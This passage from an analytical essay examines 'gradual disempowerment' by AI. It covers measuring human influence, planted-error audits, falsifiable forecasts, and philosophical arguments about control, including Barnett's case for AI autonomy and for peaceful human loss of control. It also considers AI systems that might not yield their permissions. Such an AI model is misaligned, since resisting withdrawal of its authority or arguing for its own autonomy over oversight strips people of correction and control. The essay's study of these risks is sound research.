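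In *Testing Inferences about American Politics* (2015), Omar Bashir used simulations and found that the statistical test was prone to underestimate the influence of average citizens by a wide margin. He also found that when average and affluent citizens disagreed, each group got its way about equally often. In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien found that majorities of the two groups agreed on 1,594 of the 1,779 policies. On the other 185, the affluent got what they wanted 53 per cent of the time and average citizens 47 per cent.

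Gilens answered Enns in *The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"* (2015), arguing that people who get their way only when the affluent agree with them have no protection when the affluent disagree. In a 2016 newspaper article, he and Page also objected to counting wins, because a count treats a near tie between the groups the same as a wide disagreement.

Gilens is right that the agreement proves nothing about influence. If the government had obeyed the affluent majority on every question, average citizens would still have got what they wanted on 1,594 policies, or 90 per cent of them. But the 185 disagreements do not show that average citizens had influence either. When two groups want opposite things, one of them must get its way, so a government that ignored both would also produce a roughly even split. With only 185 cases, the margin of error on the 53 per cent is about 7 points.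 The result is evidence against complete domination by the affluent, but it is compatible with both groups having equal influence or neither having any.

The regression is also weak because the effects of two measures that move together are hard to separate. Suppose policy depended entirely on the views of average citizens, and those views had a true correlation of 0.9 with the views of the affluent. Suppose also that polls measured affluent opinion perfectly, but a sixth of the variation in measured average opinion was error. In a simple regression, the estimated effect of average citizens would be about half of their real effect, and most of the rest would be attributed to the affluent, who had no effect. Gilens and Page did adjust for measurement error, but the answer then depends on whether the adjustment is right.

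More data of the same kind may not help much. Lea Elsässer, Svenja Hense and Armin Schäfer found in *Not Just Money* (2021) that German policy also followed the views of the better-off, even though private money matters much less in German campaigns. This makes it less likely that campaign donations alone explain the American result, but it doesn't show how much the worse-off could change policy if they wanted something different.

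### A starting value near zero

Gilens and Page estimate that average Americans had almost no influence over policy in 1981–2002. If this is right, AI could hardly take much influence away from them, and gradual disempowerment in American politics would mainly affect the affluent and interest groups. A measure of average Americans' influence that starts at 0.03 also has very little room to fall, so it could remain steady even if they lost all political influence.

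But the true starting value may not be near zero. The standard error of the estimate is 0.08, so the data are compatible with anything from about −0.13 to 0.19. If influence had been 0.15 and then fell to zero, a second study of the same size could easily miss the drop.

The estimate also covers only the proposals that pollsters asked about, and politicians avoid many others because they expect voters to punish them. In May 1981 the Reagan administration proposed sharp cuts to the pensions of people who retired early, and about a week later the Senate voted 96 to 0 for a resolution against the cuts. Affluent people draw pensions too, so their influence on this vote can't be separated from everybody else's. But the vote suggests that public opinion can keep politicians away from whole areas of policy, and a list of proposals would mostly miss that kind of influence. People could therefore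 have a good deal of influence to lose even if they seldom decide between the options that reach Congress.

### How far the cases carry over to AI

Oil income has replaced citizens' taxes, and precise weapons have replaced some of their military service, but nothing has yet replaced most of what people do for a state at once. Past cases are therefore a poor guide to how much influence people would lose if that happened. In 1978 Iran's government had a large oil income and a well-equipped army, but it still needed people to pump the oil and carry the guns. Strikes by oil workers halted exports that December, the army declared itself neutral in February 1979, and the government fell. A state that used AI to run its oil wells and weapons would not have depended on those workers and soldiers.

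The survival of voting rights after conscription ended is weak reassurance, because Western governments that no longer needed mass armies still needed workers, taxpayers and officials. So did Norway, which taxes its citizens' incomes heavily despite its oil. If one kind of dependence can make up for the loss of another, losing all of them together could do far more harm than the separate cases suggest. Courts, elections and habits of obeying the law might instead survive without any of them, as they have without conscription, and no past case shows which would happen.

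Who receives the money would probably also matter. Andersen and Ross found an effect of oil only after governments took the profits from foreign companies. If AI companies kept most of their profits, a government would depend on those companies and their owners, who would gain leverage over it. If the government took the profits, it would be closer to a rentier state. Ordinary citizens might lose influence in both cases, either to the companies and their owners or to whoever controls the government.

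The small Gulf monarchies may be the nearest thing to a society in which machines do the work. Roughly nine in ten residents of Qatar and the United Arab Emirates are foreigners, who do most of the work, cannot vote and can lose their right to stay if they cause trouble. The state hardly needs its own citizens' labour, but it still gives them secure jobs, housing and free health care. They live comfortably but have little say in how their country is run. However, these countries were not democracies before this arrangement, and their rulers still rely on citizens as soldiers, officials and relatives.

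## What findings would count against the claim

No past society lost every kind of dependence at once, so the best test of gradual disempowerment is what happens as AI spreads. The hypothesis combines four claims:

1. People take part in fewer of the decisions that matter.
2. Their influence falls as their participation does.
3. Outcomes then drift away from what people want.
4. People can't reverse the loss.

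Each part of the claim could turn out false while others are true. A country might hand most of its paperwork to AI while its people keep as much influence over the results as before. People might lose influence to a system that still serves them well. Outcomes might also get worse for twenty years before voters take back the decisions.

Nobody has published thresholds for all four claims, so the numbers below are only illustrations. They concern the influence of typical people.

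| Claim | Indicator | Finding in favour | Finding against | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participation falls | Share of important decisions that involve a person | Falls by half or more | Falls by less than a tenth, though AI could do the work | Five years |
| Influence falls with it | Share of planted errors that people correct; how far policy follows opinion | Both fall by a third or more | Participation halves, but the data rule out a fall of a third in either | Two years after participation halves |
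| Outcomes drift from what people want | Gap between what people want and what they get, judged by their earlier and their present wishes | The gap widens by both standards, and most where influence fell most | Influence falls by a third, but the gap widens by neither standard | Five years after influence falls by a third |
| The loss is irreversible | Attempts to return decisions to people | Serious attempts keep failing | Institutions take decisions back and still do their work | None; test every year |

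Before anyone looks at the data, supporters have to say whose influence they expect to fall. A world run by a few dozen people would refute the claim that all humans lose influence, but not the claim that typical people do. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* asks why the few dozen people in charge of the leading companies and governments would compete so hard that they lost their own power too.

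Descriptive measures can test the claims about participation and influence. Researchers can count the decisions that involve a person and check whether a person's correction took effect, without judging whether the decisions were good. Researchers who plant errors need a standard for what counts as an error, but they can use the office's own rules. For example, approving a benefit for an applicant who earns more than the legal limit is an error, even if people disagree about the limit.

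Testing for drift requires data on what people want, which may change during the study. Researchers could ask people in 2027 what they want from schools and the police, and ask the same people again in 2037. If outcomes have moved further from both sets of answers, people are getting less of what they want by either standard. If outcomes are further from the old answers but closer to the new ones, researchers can't tell from the data whether AI changed people's minds or people changed their minds on their own.

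Nobody can test whether a loss of human influence is irreversible until it has happened. Even then, a failed attempt to restore that influence shows only that this attempt failed, but a successful one counts against the claim. Small reversals have already happened. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents, and in 2025 it began recruiting people for customer service again. This is weak evidence about a more automated society, because Klarna could hire from the many people who still knew how to do the job.

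### An invented forecast

Suppose a supporter of the hypothesis makes a forecast in 2026 about one country's welfare offices and national policy. All the numbers in this example are invented.

Auditors send the offices 400 fake applications a year, each with an error. They spread these across all the offices' work, including the decisions AI makes alone, and count an error as caught if a person corrects it within a month. Other researchers estimate how much more likely the government is to adopt a change most people favour than one most people oppose.

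| | 2026 | Forecast for 2031 | Result in 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions that involve a person | 90% | 45% or less | 30% |
| Planted errors that people correct | 80% | 53% or less | 78% |
| Effect of public support on the chance of adoption | 30 points | 20 points or less | 29 points |

The share of decisions that AI makes alone has risen from 10 to 70 per cent. Human participation halved in 2029, and the two years allowed for human influence to fall as well have passed. But people catch almost as many errors as before, perhaps because AI sends them the doubtful cases and they have more time for each. Policy also responds to public opinion about as much as it did before.

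This result supports the claim that participation falls but counts against the claim that influence falls with it. It doesn't test whether a loss of influence is irreversible, because there has been no clear loss. Outcomes could still drift from what people want, but something other than a loss of influence would have to be the cause. The result also covers only one country's government, so people might still have lost influence over its companies or newspapers.

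How strongly the result counts against the claim depends on the margins of error. With 400 planted errors, the 78 per cent figure is accurate to within about 4 points, which rules out a fall to 53. If the policy figure is accurate to within 8 points, the true effect is between 21 and 37 points, which rules out a fall of a third. If the margin were 16 points, as in Gilens and Page's estimate for average Americans, the range would be 13 to 45 points. Influence over policy might then have fallen by more than half, so the result would be inconclusive.

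The policy figure can also mislead because a government may do what people want by coincidence. In an experiment that helps with this problem, Butler and Nickerson (2011) surveyed New Mexico voters about a spending proposal and gave a randomly chosen half of the state's legislators the results for their own districts. The legislators who received the results were more likely to vote as their constituents wished. Researchers could repeat this every few years to see whether politicians still change their votes when they learn what the public wants.

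### Questions that forecasters have already asked

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk, along with three "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting events. They turned the interviews into 75 forecasting questions. One asks whether AI will cause an "administrative disempowerment" by 2030. The answer is yes if AI systems in any country do at least one of five things, which include:

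- keeping 1 per cent of the population from their financial assets for a year
- preventing 5 per cent of voting-age citizens in a liberal democracy from taking part in a national election
- restricting the movement of more than 3 per cent of residents for three months

Eight superforecasters gave this an average probability of 16 per cent. On Manifold, a play-money prediction market, the estimate for *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?* was 34 per cent.

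Superforecasters and experts both rated it the most informative of the questions due to resolve by 2030, but they were rating how informative it was about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, not about human influence. On average, the superforecasters said that a yes would multiply their estimated probability of extinction by 13, and the experts said by 1.9. Only eight superforecasters and five experts answered, and McCaslin and colleagues note that one very positive opinion raised the question's score. The average of 13 is also evidence of this, because someone who gives an event a 16 per cent chance can't consistently say that it would multiply another probability by more than about six. At least one superforecaster must therefore have thought the event much less likely than that.

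The question is a poor test of gradual disempowerment, because ordinary fraud prevention could lead to a yes answer. Manifold mentions that British banks froze nearly 800,000 accounts in 2019/2020 over possible financial crime. If each belonged to a different person, that was about 1.2 per cent of the population. If AI systems had frozen them for a year, the answer might have been yes. A no answer would be just as hard to interpret, since people could vote, travel and use their bank accounts freely even if their votes made no difference to policy.

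Another question asks whether AI will be buying more than $1 million of goods or services a year on its own by 2030. The superforecasters said a yes would hardly change their estimate of extinction risk. The experts ranked the question second among those for 2030, though only four of them rated it. People can therefore expect the same fall in participation but disagree about its consequences.

Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a series based on the same study, uses a format that would suit this disagreement better. Forecasters give two forecasts of extinction, one if an indicator event happens and one if it doesn't. They could also forecast how many planted errors people will catch in 2031 if participation halves, and how many if it doesn't. The difference between the two forecasts would show how closely each forecaster thinks influence follows participation.

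### Explaining away a failed forecast

When a forecast fails, its author can always blame something other than the hypothesis. As the physicist Pierre Duhem explained in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906), an experiment never tests a hypothesis in isolation. Deriving a prediction also requires auxiliary assumptions, about things like the instruments and the surrounding conditions, and any of these could be wrong.

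Blaming an auxiliary assumption can be right. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers kept Newton's law of gravity and gave up the assumption that they knew all the planets. Urbain Le Verrier calculated where an unknown planet should be, and in 1846 observers in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of that position. Le Verrier later tried to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit with another unknown planet, Vulcan. Nobody found it, and Einstein's theory of gravity eventually explained the orbit without it. Both of his explanations were reasonable to try, because other people could check them.

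The forecast about welfare offices depends on the assumptions that two years is long enough for influence to fall, that economic growth doesn't hide the effect, and that the indicators measure influence. If the forecast failed, a supporter could reject any of these assumptions instead of the claim.

A proponent of the hypothesis might say that the effect is delayed. If she says this only after no effect is found, she avoids counting the result against the hypothesis without giving up any support that a positive result would have provided. If she allows for a delay beforehand, both results become weaker evidence. Suppose she says in 2026 that there is an 80 per cent chance that people will catch a third fewer planted errors by 2031 if the hypothesis is true, and a 20 per cent chance if it is false. Someone who gives the hypothesis a 50 per cent chance should raise that to 80 per cent if the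 fall occurs and lower it to 20 per cent if it doesn't. If she allows for a long delay by changing the 80 per cent to 40 and leaving the 20 per cent unchanged, the same person should raise it only to 67 per cent after a fall and lower it only to 43 per cent otherwise.

A delay is quite plausible for the hypothesis as a whole. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, sceptics and people worried about AI looked for questions that might explain their disagreement about existential catastrophe by 2100. The median pair's forecasts were 22.7 percentage points apart, and one of the best questions that would resolve by 2030 was expected to close that gap by about 1.2 points. The claim that influence falls with participation should be easier to test, because researchers can already measure participation. The table also counts time from the point when participation halves, so slow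 adoption of AI doesn't count against the claim.

Economic growth could hide drift, since a richer country can give people more of what they want even while its institutions become less responsive. Growth is a much weaker explanation if the planted errors show no drift, because it doesn't correct mistakes in people's files. To check whether growth is hiding drift, researchers could compare regions that grew equally fast. Suppose the share of people who get the public services they want rises by 10 points in regions where AI took over few decisions and by 4 points in regions where it took over many. If the regions are otherwise similar, growth has hidden a loss of 6 points. If the share rises by 10 points in both, growth can't explain why no drift appeared.

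Supporters and critics of the hypothesis can both complain that researchers used the wrong indicator, and the complaint is often justified. Critics would rightly object if supporters treated banks' use of AI to freeze suspicious accounts as confirming the hypothesis. One commenter on Manifold thought the criteria were far from what most people would call administrative disempowerment, which sounded to them more like AI taking over a national government. Both sides can reduce these disputes by agreeing on the indicator, the threshold and the meaning of each result before anyone collects the data.

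Stating thresholds beforehand doesn't solve Duhem's problem, because the supporter can still reject an assumption later. But everyone can see that she has changed her forecast. If she says planted errors were the wrong indicator, she should name a better one and make a new forecast with it. After several failed forecasts, each followed by a new indicator, other people would have good reason to give up on the hypothesis even though no single result had refuted it.

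### Human signatures and Goodhart's law

Institutions might also change their behaviour to satisfy the measure. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once authorities use it for control, an observation now known as Goodhart's law. When the British government set a target for patients to see a family doctor within 48 hours, some practices stopped taking bookings more than 48 hours ahead. Similarly, an agency that had to involve a person in 90 per cent of its decisions could hire someone to sign them all without reading them.

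*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that formal channels for objecting to AI decisions can speed up disempowerment. An institution that appears to consider objections gains legitimacy, which it can use to hand over more decisions to AI. The paper calls this "legitimacy laundering". Researchers can investigate whether it is happening in a particular institution by counting how many objections change the decision and checking whether the institution delegates more after opening the channel.

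The best way to guard against Goodhart's law is to test whether people's involvement makes a difference, preferably with outside testers who arrive unannounced. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover teams from the US Department of Homeland Security had carried mock explosives or banned weapons past airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. Human screeners were present, so measuring participation would not have revealed the problem.

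Staff could learn to recognise planted errors, or an AI system could point them out. Auditors would have to keep changing the errors and make the fictitious files resemble real ones. This measure is still harder to cheat than a count of signatures, because staff who can't tell which errors are planted can catch them only by looking for errors in general.

A person also needs to be free to disagree. Fujimoto and Benz recount how a Soviet early-warning system reported five American missiles in September 1983. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm and did not pass the warning to his leaders, although procedure required him to. He was right, since the satellites had detected sunlight on clouds. If he had followed procedure, he would still have satisfied any rule requiring human involvement. Fujimoto and Benz ask whether military AI systems can allow this kind of disobedience.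 Tracking the careers of people who overrule such systems, including those who turn out to be wrong, would provide part of the answer.

### Finding out too late

A more serious objection is that the test might give a clear answer only after people can no longer recover their influence. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* proposes a "reversibility threshold", beyond which normal institutional processes can't restore lost human capacity. Rebuilding that capacity would take more sustained investment than institutions could justify when AI was doing the work better. The paper doesn't identify where this threshold lies for any major system.

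MIT describes a model in which such a threshold could arise. People's own learning maintains a stock of general knowledge that everyone relies on, and very accurate AI gives them less reason to learn. In the model, moderately accurate AI can leave people better off overall, while very accurate AI leaves them worse off, and there can be a tipping point in the stock of knowledge. If real institutions behave like this, an office's results could improve for years while its staff were losing the ability to manage without AI.

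Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations and governments track who belongs to decisive coalitions over time, because no single change is likely to look catastrophic. They also recommend checking whether human decision-making could be restored, which requires keeping the necessary expertise, institutional knowledge and means of deliberation.

These restoration checks could cover each of the three reasons Boudreaux gave RAND for thinking the loss might be permanent. An office could test whether people still have the skills by working without AI for a week and comparing its speed and error rate with those of a normal week. It could estimate how much work removing AI would take by listing every procedure that would have to change and timing a few of the changes. It could check whether an AI system would give up its authority by withdrawing one of the system's permissions and seeing whether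 the system stops using it.

The trend in these checks can reveal a problem while other indicators still look healthy. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a welfare office can go 30 days without AI before claimants start missing payments. Restoring human decision-making takes 5 days in 2027, 10 in 2028 and 20 in 2029. If the time doubles again, it will take 40 days in 2030, which is longer than the office can go without AI. Its managers could foresee this in 2029, even if staff were still catching 80 per cent of planted errors.

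Passing such a check is only weak evidence against irreversibility. An office that works without AI for a week may still rely on banks, suppliers and other offices that use it, and they might all fail if they tried to stop using it together. An organisation may also be able to return decisions to people but unwilling to while rivals keep using AI. Failed checks are more useful, because a government can act on them before it knows whether the loss is permanent. The government could decide in advance that any office that fails must stop handing decisions to AI until it passes.

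## Whether influence matters when human values are poor

If every measure shows that people in some country have lost influence, and every attempt to restore it has failed, that would confirm gradual disempowerment there. But it would not show that the loss was bad, because people have often used their influence to do terrible things.

In February 1861, Texan voters approved leaving the United States by about 46,000 votes to 15,000, after a convention had declared that the state was seceding largely to protect slavery. Enslaved people made up 30 per cent of the population and couldn't vote. Even if they could have, a united free population would have outvoted them. High influence can therefore go with bad outcomes, and low influence might go with good ones:

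| | Good outcomes | Bad outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| High influence | Residents vote to clean up their river, and the council does it | A majority votes to keep slavery |
| Low influence | Humans in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels | People go hungry because AI operations outbid them for farmland |

Banks's Culture is a civilisation run by vastly intelligent AI systems, the Minds. Its human citizens live for centuries, don't need money and can do almost anything they like. They have some influence, since the Culture votes before going to war and people who disagree can leave. But the Minds run the ships and habitats where people live, and hardly any human could check their work.

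Most people would think the Culture a better society than slaveholding Texas, so human influence can't be all that matters. But people who choose to hand over decisions can only hope that whatever takes them over will be as kind as the AI Minds that run the Culture.

### The argument from correction

One argument for keeping influence accepts that human values may be poor. It has three premises:

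1. Any judgement about what is good may be mistaken.
2. People with influence can correct such mistakes.
3. People can't rely on anyone else to correct them.

If all three are true, people who lose their influence may be stuck with their society's mistakes, however well they live at the time. The argument is about control rather than just influence, because people can have some effect on what happens and still be unable to correct a mistake.

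Boudreaux told RAND that agency "lets us set and pursue every other value that we care about". This explains why people should want to keep their own influence, because they will need it whatever they come to think is good. But agency also lets people pursue bad values, and the Texan voters used their influence to defend slavery. Their influence was good for other people only if it made them, or somebody else, more likely to correct the mistake.

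Most people would accept that judgements about what is good can be mistaken, especially those who think human values are poor. AI systems can be mistaken too, since they learn their values from human writing and from the people who train them. If Texans in 1861 had built an AI system that applied their values faithfully and allowed no revision, slavery could have lasted as long as the system did.

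The historical evidence that people correct their mistakes is mixed. In 1792, about 390,000 Britons signed petitions against the slave trade, which Britons had taken part in for more than two centuries. Parliament abolished the trade in 1807 and in 1833 passed a law to end slavery in most of the empire. In the United States, abolition took a war that killed more than 600,000 people.

Enslaved people also helped end slavery themselves. In the French colony of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, they had no votes, but they did nearly all the work and greatly outnumbered everyone else. They revolted in 1791, and France abolished slavery in 1794.

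Swiss men voted two to one against women's suffrage in a 1959 referendum, then accepted it by almost the same margin in 1971. But the men of one canton, Appenzell Innerrhoden, kept refusing women a vote in cantonal affairs until the federal court overruled them in 1990.

Animals have gained much less. In 2018 about 63 per cent of California voters approved minimum space requirements for hens, pigs and calves, but in 2022 about 63 per cent of Swiss voters rejected a ban on factory farming. Worldwide, people still slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year. Animals can't petition, vote or organise a revolt, however widely influence is spread among humans.

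These cases support a weaker premise than the original, which is that people with influence sometimes correct their mistakes, usually slowly, and that it helps if those who suffer from them have some leverage too. Influence held by a few rulers is therefore much less useful for correcting mistakes than influence spread across a population. Even widespread influence won't help if AI systems have shaped the wants people use to judge the results.

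### Whether AI systems would correct mistakes better

An AI system might correct moral mistakes better than voters do, because it wouldn't profit from slavery or enjoy eating meat. It could compare every published argument on a question, and point out that people apply a principle to dogs but not to pigs. The Swiss court's ruling also shows that correction doesn't have to come from voters.

How much this matters depends on whether the AI system can correct its own mistakes. Suppose people get 20 per cent of important policies wrong but correct a quarter of their remaining errors each decade. An AI system gets only 5 per cent wrong, but nobody ever corrects those. If every error does the same harm per decade, the total harm after *n* decades is:

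- under people, 80 × (1 − 0.75ⁿ)
- under the AI system, 5*n*

People do worse than the AI system for the first five decades and better from the sixth, when their error rate falls to 4.7 per cent. But the total harm under people remains higher for almost 160 years. If the AI system also corrected a quarter of its errors each decade, people would always do worse. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate that the argument from correction works only if the time horizon is long or the AI system's mistakes are severe.

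It is hard to measure how well an AI system corrects moral mistakes. Researchers can't test this by planting errors, because no office has rules for wrongs that nobody has recognised yet. They could train a model only on writing from before 1750, when few authors condemned slavery, and see whether it reasoned its way to rejecting slavery. Success would be encouraging, but people have since corrected that mistake themselves, and the model might only be repeating the few early critics.

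Suppose an AI system concludes that some common practice is deeply wrong. If it can give people good reasons, they can end the practice themselves and keep their influence. If it can't convince them, they have no way to tell whether the system has better judgement than they do or has gone wrong.

The argument from correction doesn't require people to make every decision, though. AI systems could look for mistakes, propose reforms and run whole services, as long as people could reject the proposals and take back the work. For example, the British government has let the Bank of England set interest rates since 1997, but Parliament could end that arrangement with a new law.

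In his interview with Wiblin, Duvenaud gives a similar reason for keeping control. He would like something like existing humans to decide what happens to the rest of the universe, so that competition doesn't lead to a future nobody endorses. They could still let AI systems inherit the universe if they later concluded that they should, but they could not reverse a loss of control.

Wiblin objected that some things may be good whatever anyone thinks of them, in which case AI systems might bring them about after people had lost control. Satisfying the preferences of AI systems might also be good. Duvenaud, who believes that what is good depends on what is in people's heads, replied that a future in which people died but their desires came true would be a "weird corner case". His reply doesn't quite answer the objection, because people who had lost control might still be alive and comfortable.

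But the case for keeping control doesn't depend on Duvenaud's view of morality. Someone who believes in objective values can also want to keep the choice open, as long as they expect people to get better at recognising those values. Waiting does harm, however, if AI systems already have interests that people are neglecting.

### The kindly master

The argument from correction would not apply to a ruler who was guaranteed never to make a mistake. Some philosophers think it would still be wrong for people to live under such a ruler.

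In *Domination and Subordination* (2026), the political philosopher Philip Pettit defends a view of freedom that he traces to ancient Rome. In an interview with the magazine Persuasion, he explains that the Romans illustrated it with a slave who had a kind master. The slave might do as he liked all day, but the Romans considered him unfree because he could do so only if his master let him.

In Pettit's terms, an agent dominates a person if it can interfere in that person's choices more or less at will, even if it never does. Interference includes removing an option, penalizing it, lying about it, or threatening to do any of these. His modern example is an employer who could dismiss staff for their political opinions but lets them say what they like at election time, so their freedom to speak depends on his permission.

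Pettit thinks domination is clearly objectionable when it affects basic liberties, which are the choices people need to flourish in their society, such as speaking, moving house and making contracts. In his view, people have enough protection when they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference.

On this view, the humans in the Culture have a complaint however well the Minds treat them, even if they never notice the Minds' power over them. Pettit allows that a person may discover such power only afterwards. The view fits gradual disempowerment well because people might not experience the loss of agency as a harm. Boudreaux told RAND that it might feel like "a relief".

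The idea is also partly descriptive. When Pettit calls power arbitrary, he means that nobody checks it, not that its use is unfair. Two people can agree that an AI system can freeze bank accounts unchecked, even if they disagree about whose accounts it should freeze. They may still disagree about which liberties are basic, which is a question of values.

Our reaction to the kindly master may mislead us about AI. Slavery is wrong in many ways, or "heavily overdetermined", as the philosopher Jake Zuehl put it in a remark Pettit quotes. A slave with a kind master is still somebody's property, the master's heirs may sell him, and other people look down on him. None of this has to be true of a human in the Culture, so it's unclear how much of our reaction should carry over.

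Niko Kolodny raises a different objection in *The Pecking Order* (2023). As Pettit reports it, the worry about domination is only that the master behaves badly in "some counterfactual world", when we should care about what happens in the actual one. Pettit replies that if an agent can interfere with you now, its power over you is a fact about the actual world, but if such an agent only might appear one day, nobody dominates you yet. So an AI system dominates you if it could freeze your account today, but not if somebody might build it next year.

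This reply works, but it limits what the idea can show about gradual disempowerment. Domination requires an agent, which Pettit describes as a system that reliably pursues a goal across varying circumstances. Even a team with a few fixed plans can qualify. Lifeguards would dominate swimmers if they had unlimited power to decide who was fit to swim, and an AI system that decided who could open a bank account would have much the same power over applicants.

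But the loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues fear comes largely from competition between firms and states, which isn't an agent. Pettit denies that separate agents dominate someone merely because they could join together and interfere. If thousands of companies each replaced their staff with AI, people could lose most of their influence over the economy without anything dominating them. Pettit's complaint would apply to a particular government or AI system that could then treat them however it liked.

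### Agency and equal standing

Sen gives a reason to value influence that doesn't require anyone to dominate anyone else. He distinguishes people's well-being from their agency, which is their ability to achieve the goals they value, including goals that do nothing for their own welfare. A campaigner who gives up her evenings to stop a motorway may end up tired and unhappy, but she gains as an agent if she succeeds. A system that kept everyone healthy and entertained could still leave them unable to achieve anything for anybody else. Banks recognised this problem in *Consider Phlebas* (1987), where he writes that the one desire the Culture can't satisfy from within is the desire not to feel useless.

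Agency doesn't always require control. In one of Sen's examples, a man is unconscious after a road accident, and a doctor must choose between two treatments. One would be slightly better for him, but his companion knows he would refuse it because its development involved cruel experiments on animals. Sen argues that giving him the other treatment respects his liberty, although he controls nothing. By the same reasoning, an AI system that did what people would have chosen, even when that was worse for them, would preserve part of their agency, but not all of it, since Sen distinguishes seeing a goal come about from helping to bring it about.

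The main difficulty for arguments of this kind is that one person has very little influence over a collective decision. If 100 million voters tossed coins, each would have a Banzhaf score of about 1 in 12,500. Real elections are rarely that close. Andrew Gelman, Nate Silver and Aaron Edlin estimated that an average American had about a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election. If a voter has only that much influence, it is hard to see why losing it would matter much to her agency.

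There are two answers. First, people have far more influence over their own work, homes and families than over national policy, so for Sen a measured loss of that influence should count for more than a loss of influence through voting. Second, to be protected against domination, a person needs only a check on the government, which voters can provide together.

In *Rule Over None II*, Kolodny (2014) avoids the difficulty by arguing that democracy is valuable because it helps people live as social equals, not because it gives them what they want or lets them govern themselves. Two citizens who each have a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding an election are equals, however small that chance is. If only one of them may vote, the other has a complaint, even though she has lost almost no influence.

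But if everyone loses influence equally, nobody has that complaint. Kolodny holds that only individual people can make someone inferior, and, according to Pettit, he thinks it "a kind of category mistake" to rank a person below a collective body. The same seems to follow for AI systems that are not persons. If they took over every public decision and left all humans equally powerless, nobody would be inferior to anyone else. Kolodny does allow that being subject to an alien power may be objectionable in itself, but he considers inferiority more serious. On his view, then, a world in which a few owners direct the AI systems is much more objectionable than one in which nobody does.

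### The impartial case for disempowerment

Matthew Barnett argues that gradual disempowerment could be good. In his Effective Altruism Forum essay *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* (2025), he distinguishes violent disempowerment from a peaceful kind in which people's share of wealth, prestige and decision-making shrinks but they keep their rights and live well. In a comment on *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI*, he accepts a world where people receive less than 1 per cent of all income, as long as they have a high standard of living and AI systems treat them well.

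In a January 2025 comment on the online summary of Kulveit and colleagues' paper, Barnett wrote that few people regret the decline of the aristocracy, because aristocrats didn't necessarily become worse off and most other people gained. If AI systems have interests too, humans may be in the aristocrats' position.

His essay gives several reasons to think that AI systems will have such interests. Consciousness seems widespread among animals, which suggests that it does something useful and might arise in machines that do similar things. Advanced systems are also likely to have complex preferences, and Barnett leans towards the view that preferences are what matter morally. It would then be arbitrary to disregard a mind because it runs on chips. People let children grow up, become powerful and pursue aims their parents don't share. He asks readers to imagine parents who engineered a child to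 serve them and rewrote the child's mind whenever it wanted something else. Most people would be horrified, but he thinks AI developers plan to treat AI systems in much the same way.

If he is right about their interests, insisting on permanent human control would resemble an aristocrat's defence of his own class. But commenters on the essay doubted that AI systems would benefit if people gave up control. One pointed out that a system might have sophisticated abilities but no experiences, in which case people could give up their influence for nobody's sake. Another noted that companies shape the preferences of the systems they train. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet had legal rights, the commenter wrote, Anthropic could ask it nicely to sign them away. Giving AI systems rights might then increase the influence of the companies that make them.

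Other critics doubt that peaceful disempowerment would stay peaceful. Barnett answers that every individual today is far weaker than the rest of society combined, yet lives safely because the law protects them. But people uphold such laws partly because they need the same protection themselves, and AI systems might not need a legal order that includes humans. They might want secure property rights among themselves without extending them to humans, just as slaveholders had reliable property law for free people and none for the people they owned.

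An impartial standpoint might not protect people either. Duvenaud described to Wiblin a future in which a few humans live in luxury on an acre of land, and the rest of society comes to see them as criminally wasteful because the same land and energy could support millions of virtual beings who seem more deserving. Moral reasoning that counts all minds equally may lead to the conclusion that the humans should be moved out. Barnett would not call the result peaceful if it left people impoverished, but the principle that makes him welcome AI systems gives no special reason to let humans keep their land.

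The commenter who would accept any "better and smarter" system in place of human rule can argue from the human record alone, without assuming that AI systems have interests. If a system would end factory farming and prevent most wars, keeping people in charge would mean letting billions of animals suffer so that voters keep their influence. It seems right that enough suffering would outweigh any value influence has in itself.

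That is a reason to hand over particular decisions once a system has proved reliable at them. Making the transfer irreversible needs a further argument, because a reversible transfer brings the same benefits for as long as it works. One might argue that people with poor values would take the decisions back and reopen the factory farms. This is a real drawback of letting people change their minds, but avoiding it means betting that the system will never make a mistake worse than the ones it prevents.

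### Control over others

In *A new control problem?*, Nyholm (2022) argues that the value of control depends on who controls whom, although writers on AI safety usually treat more control as better. Many philosophers think self-control is good in itself, but control over another adult is usually bad in itself, even when it is useful. This distinction applies to every measure of human influence.

Nyholm applies this to AI in two ways. If an AI system is an extension of its users' own agency, controlling it is a form of self-control, so a hospital or an army that keeps control of its systems shows a kind of virtue. If an AI system is a person, people face what he calls a dilemma, because losing control of it may be dangerous and keeping control may be wrong. He doubts that robots will ever be persons, but he thinks that complete control over a robot that looks and behaves like one would still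 symbolise something wrong. He therefore advises against building humanlike robots without a very strong reason.

Human influence over other people works the same way. When the United States abolished slavery in 1865, slaveholders lost a great deal of influence, and that loss was good. A measure that tracked only their influence would have counted abolition as a large loss. When husbands lost legal authority over their wives' property, their wives gained it.

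Gradual disempowerment mostly threatens something different, which is people's influence over their own economy, government and culture. Nyholm cites the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who lists control over one's environment, through political participation, work and property, among ten capabilities that are valuable in themselves. But people also have influence over animals, and may turn out to have it over AI systems with interests of their own. If AI systems can be persons, the objection to the kindly master applies to their owners too. That would be a reason for people and AI systems to limit each other's power, but not for people to give up influence over their own lives.

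### What a measured loss would establish

Suppose that people in one country correct 80 per cent of the errors planted in its public services in 2026, but only 30 per cent in 2046. By then, changing the governing party no longer changes policy, and people can't restore either kind of influence. But they are healthier and more satisfied than they were in 2026.

| View | What the loss would establish | What else one would need to know |
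|---|---|---|
| Only outcomes matter | Nothing bad so far | Whether outcomes will stay good |
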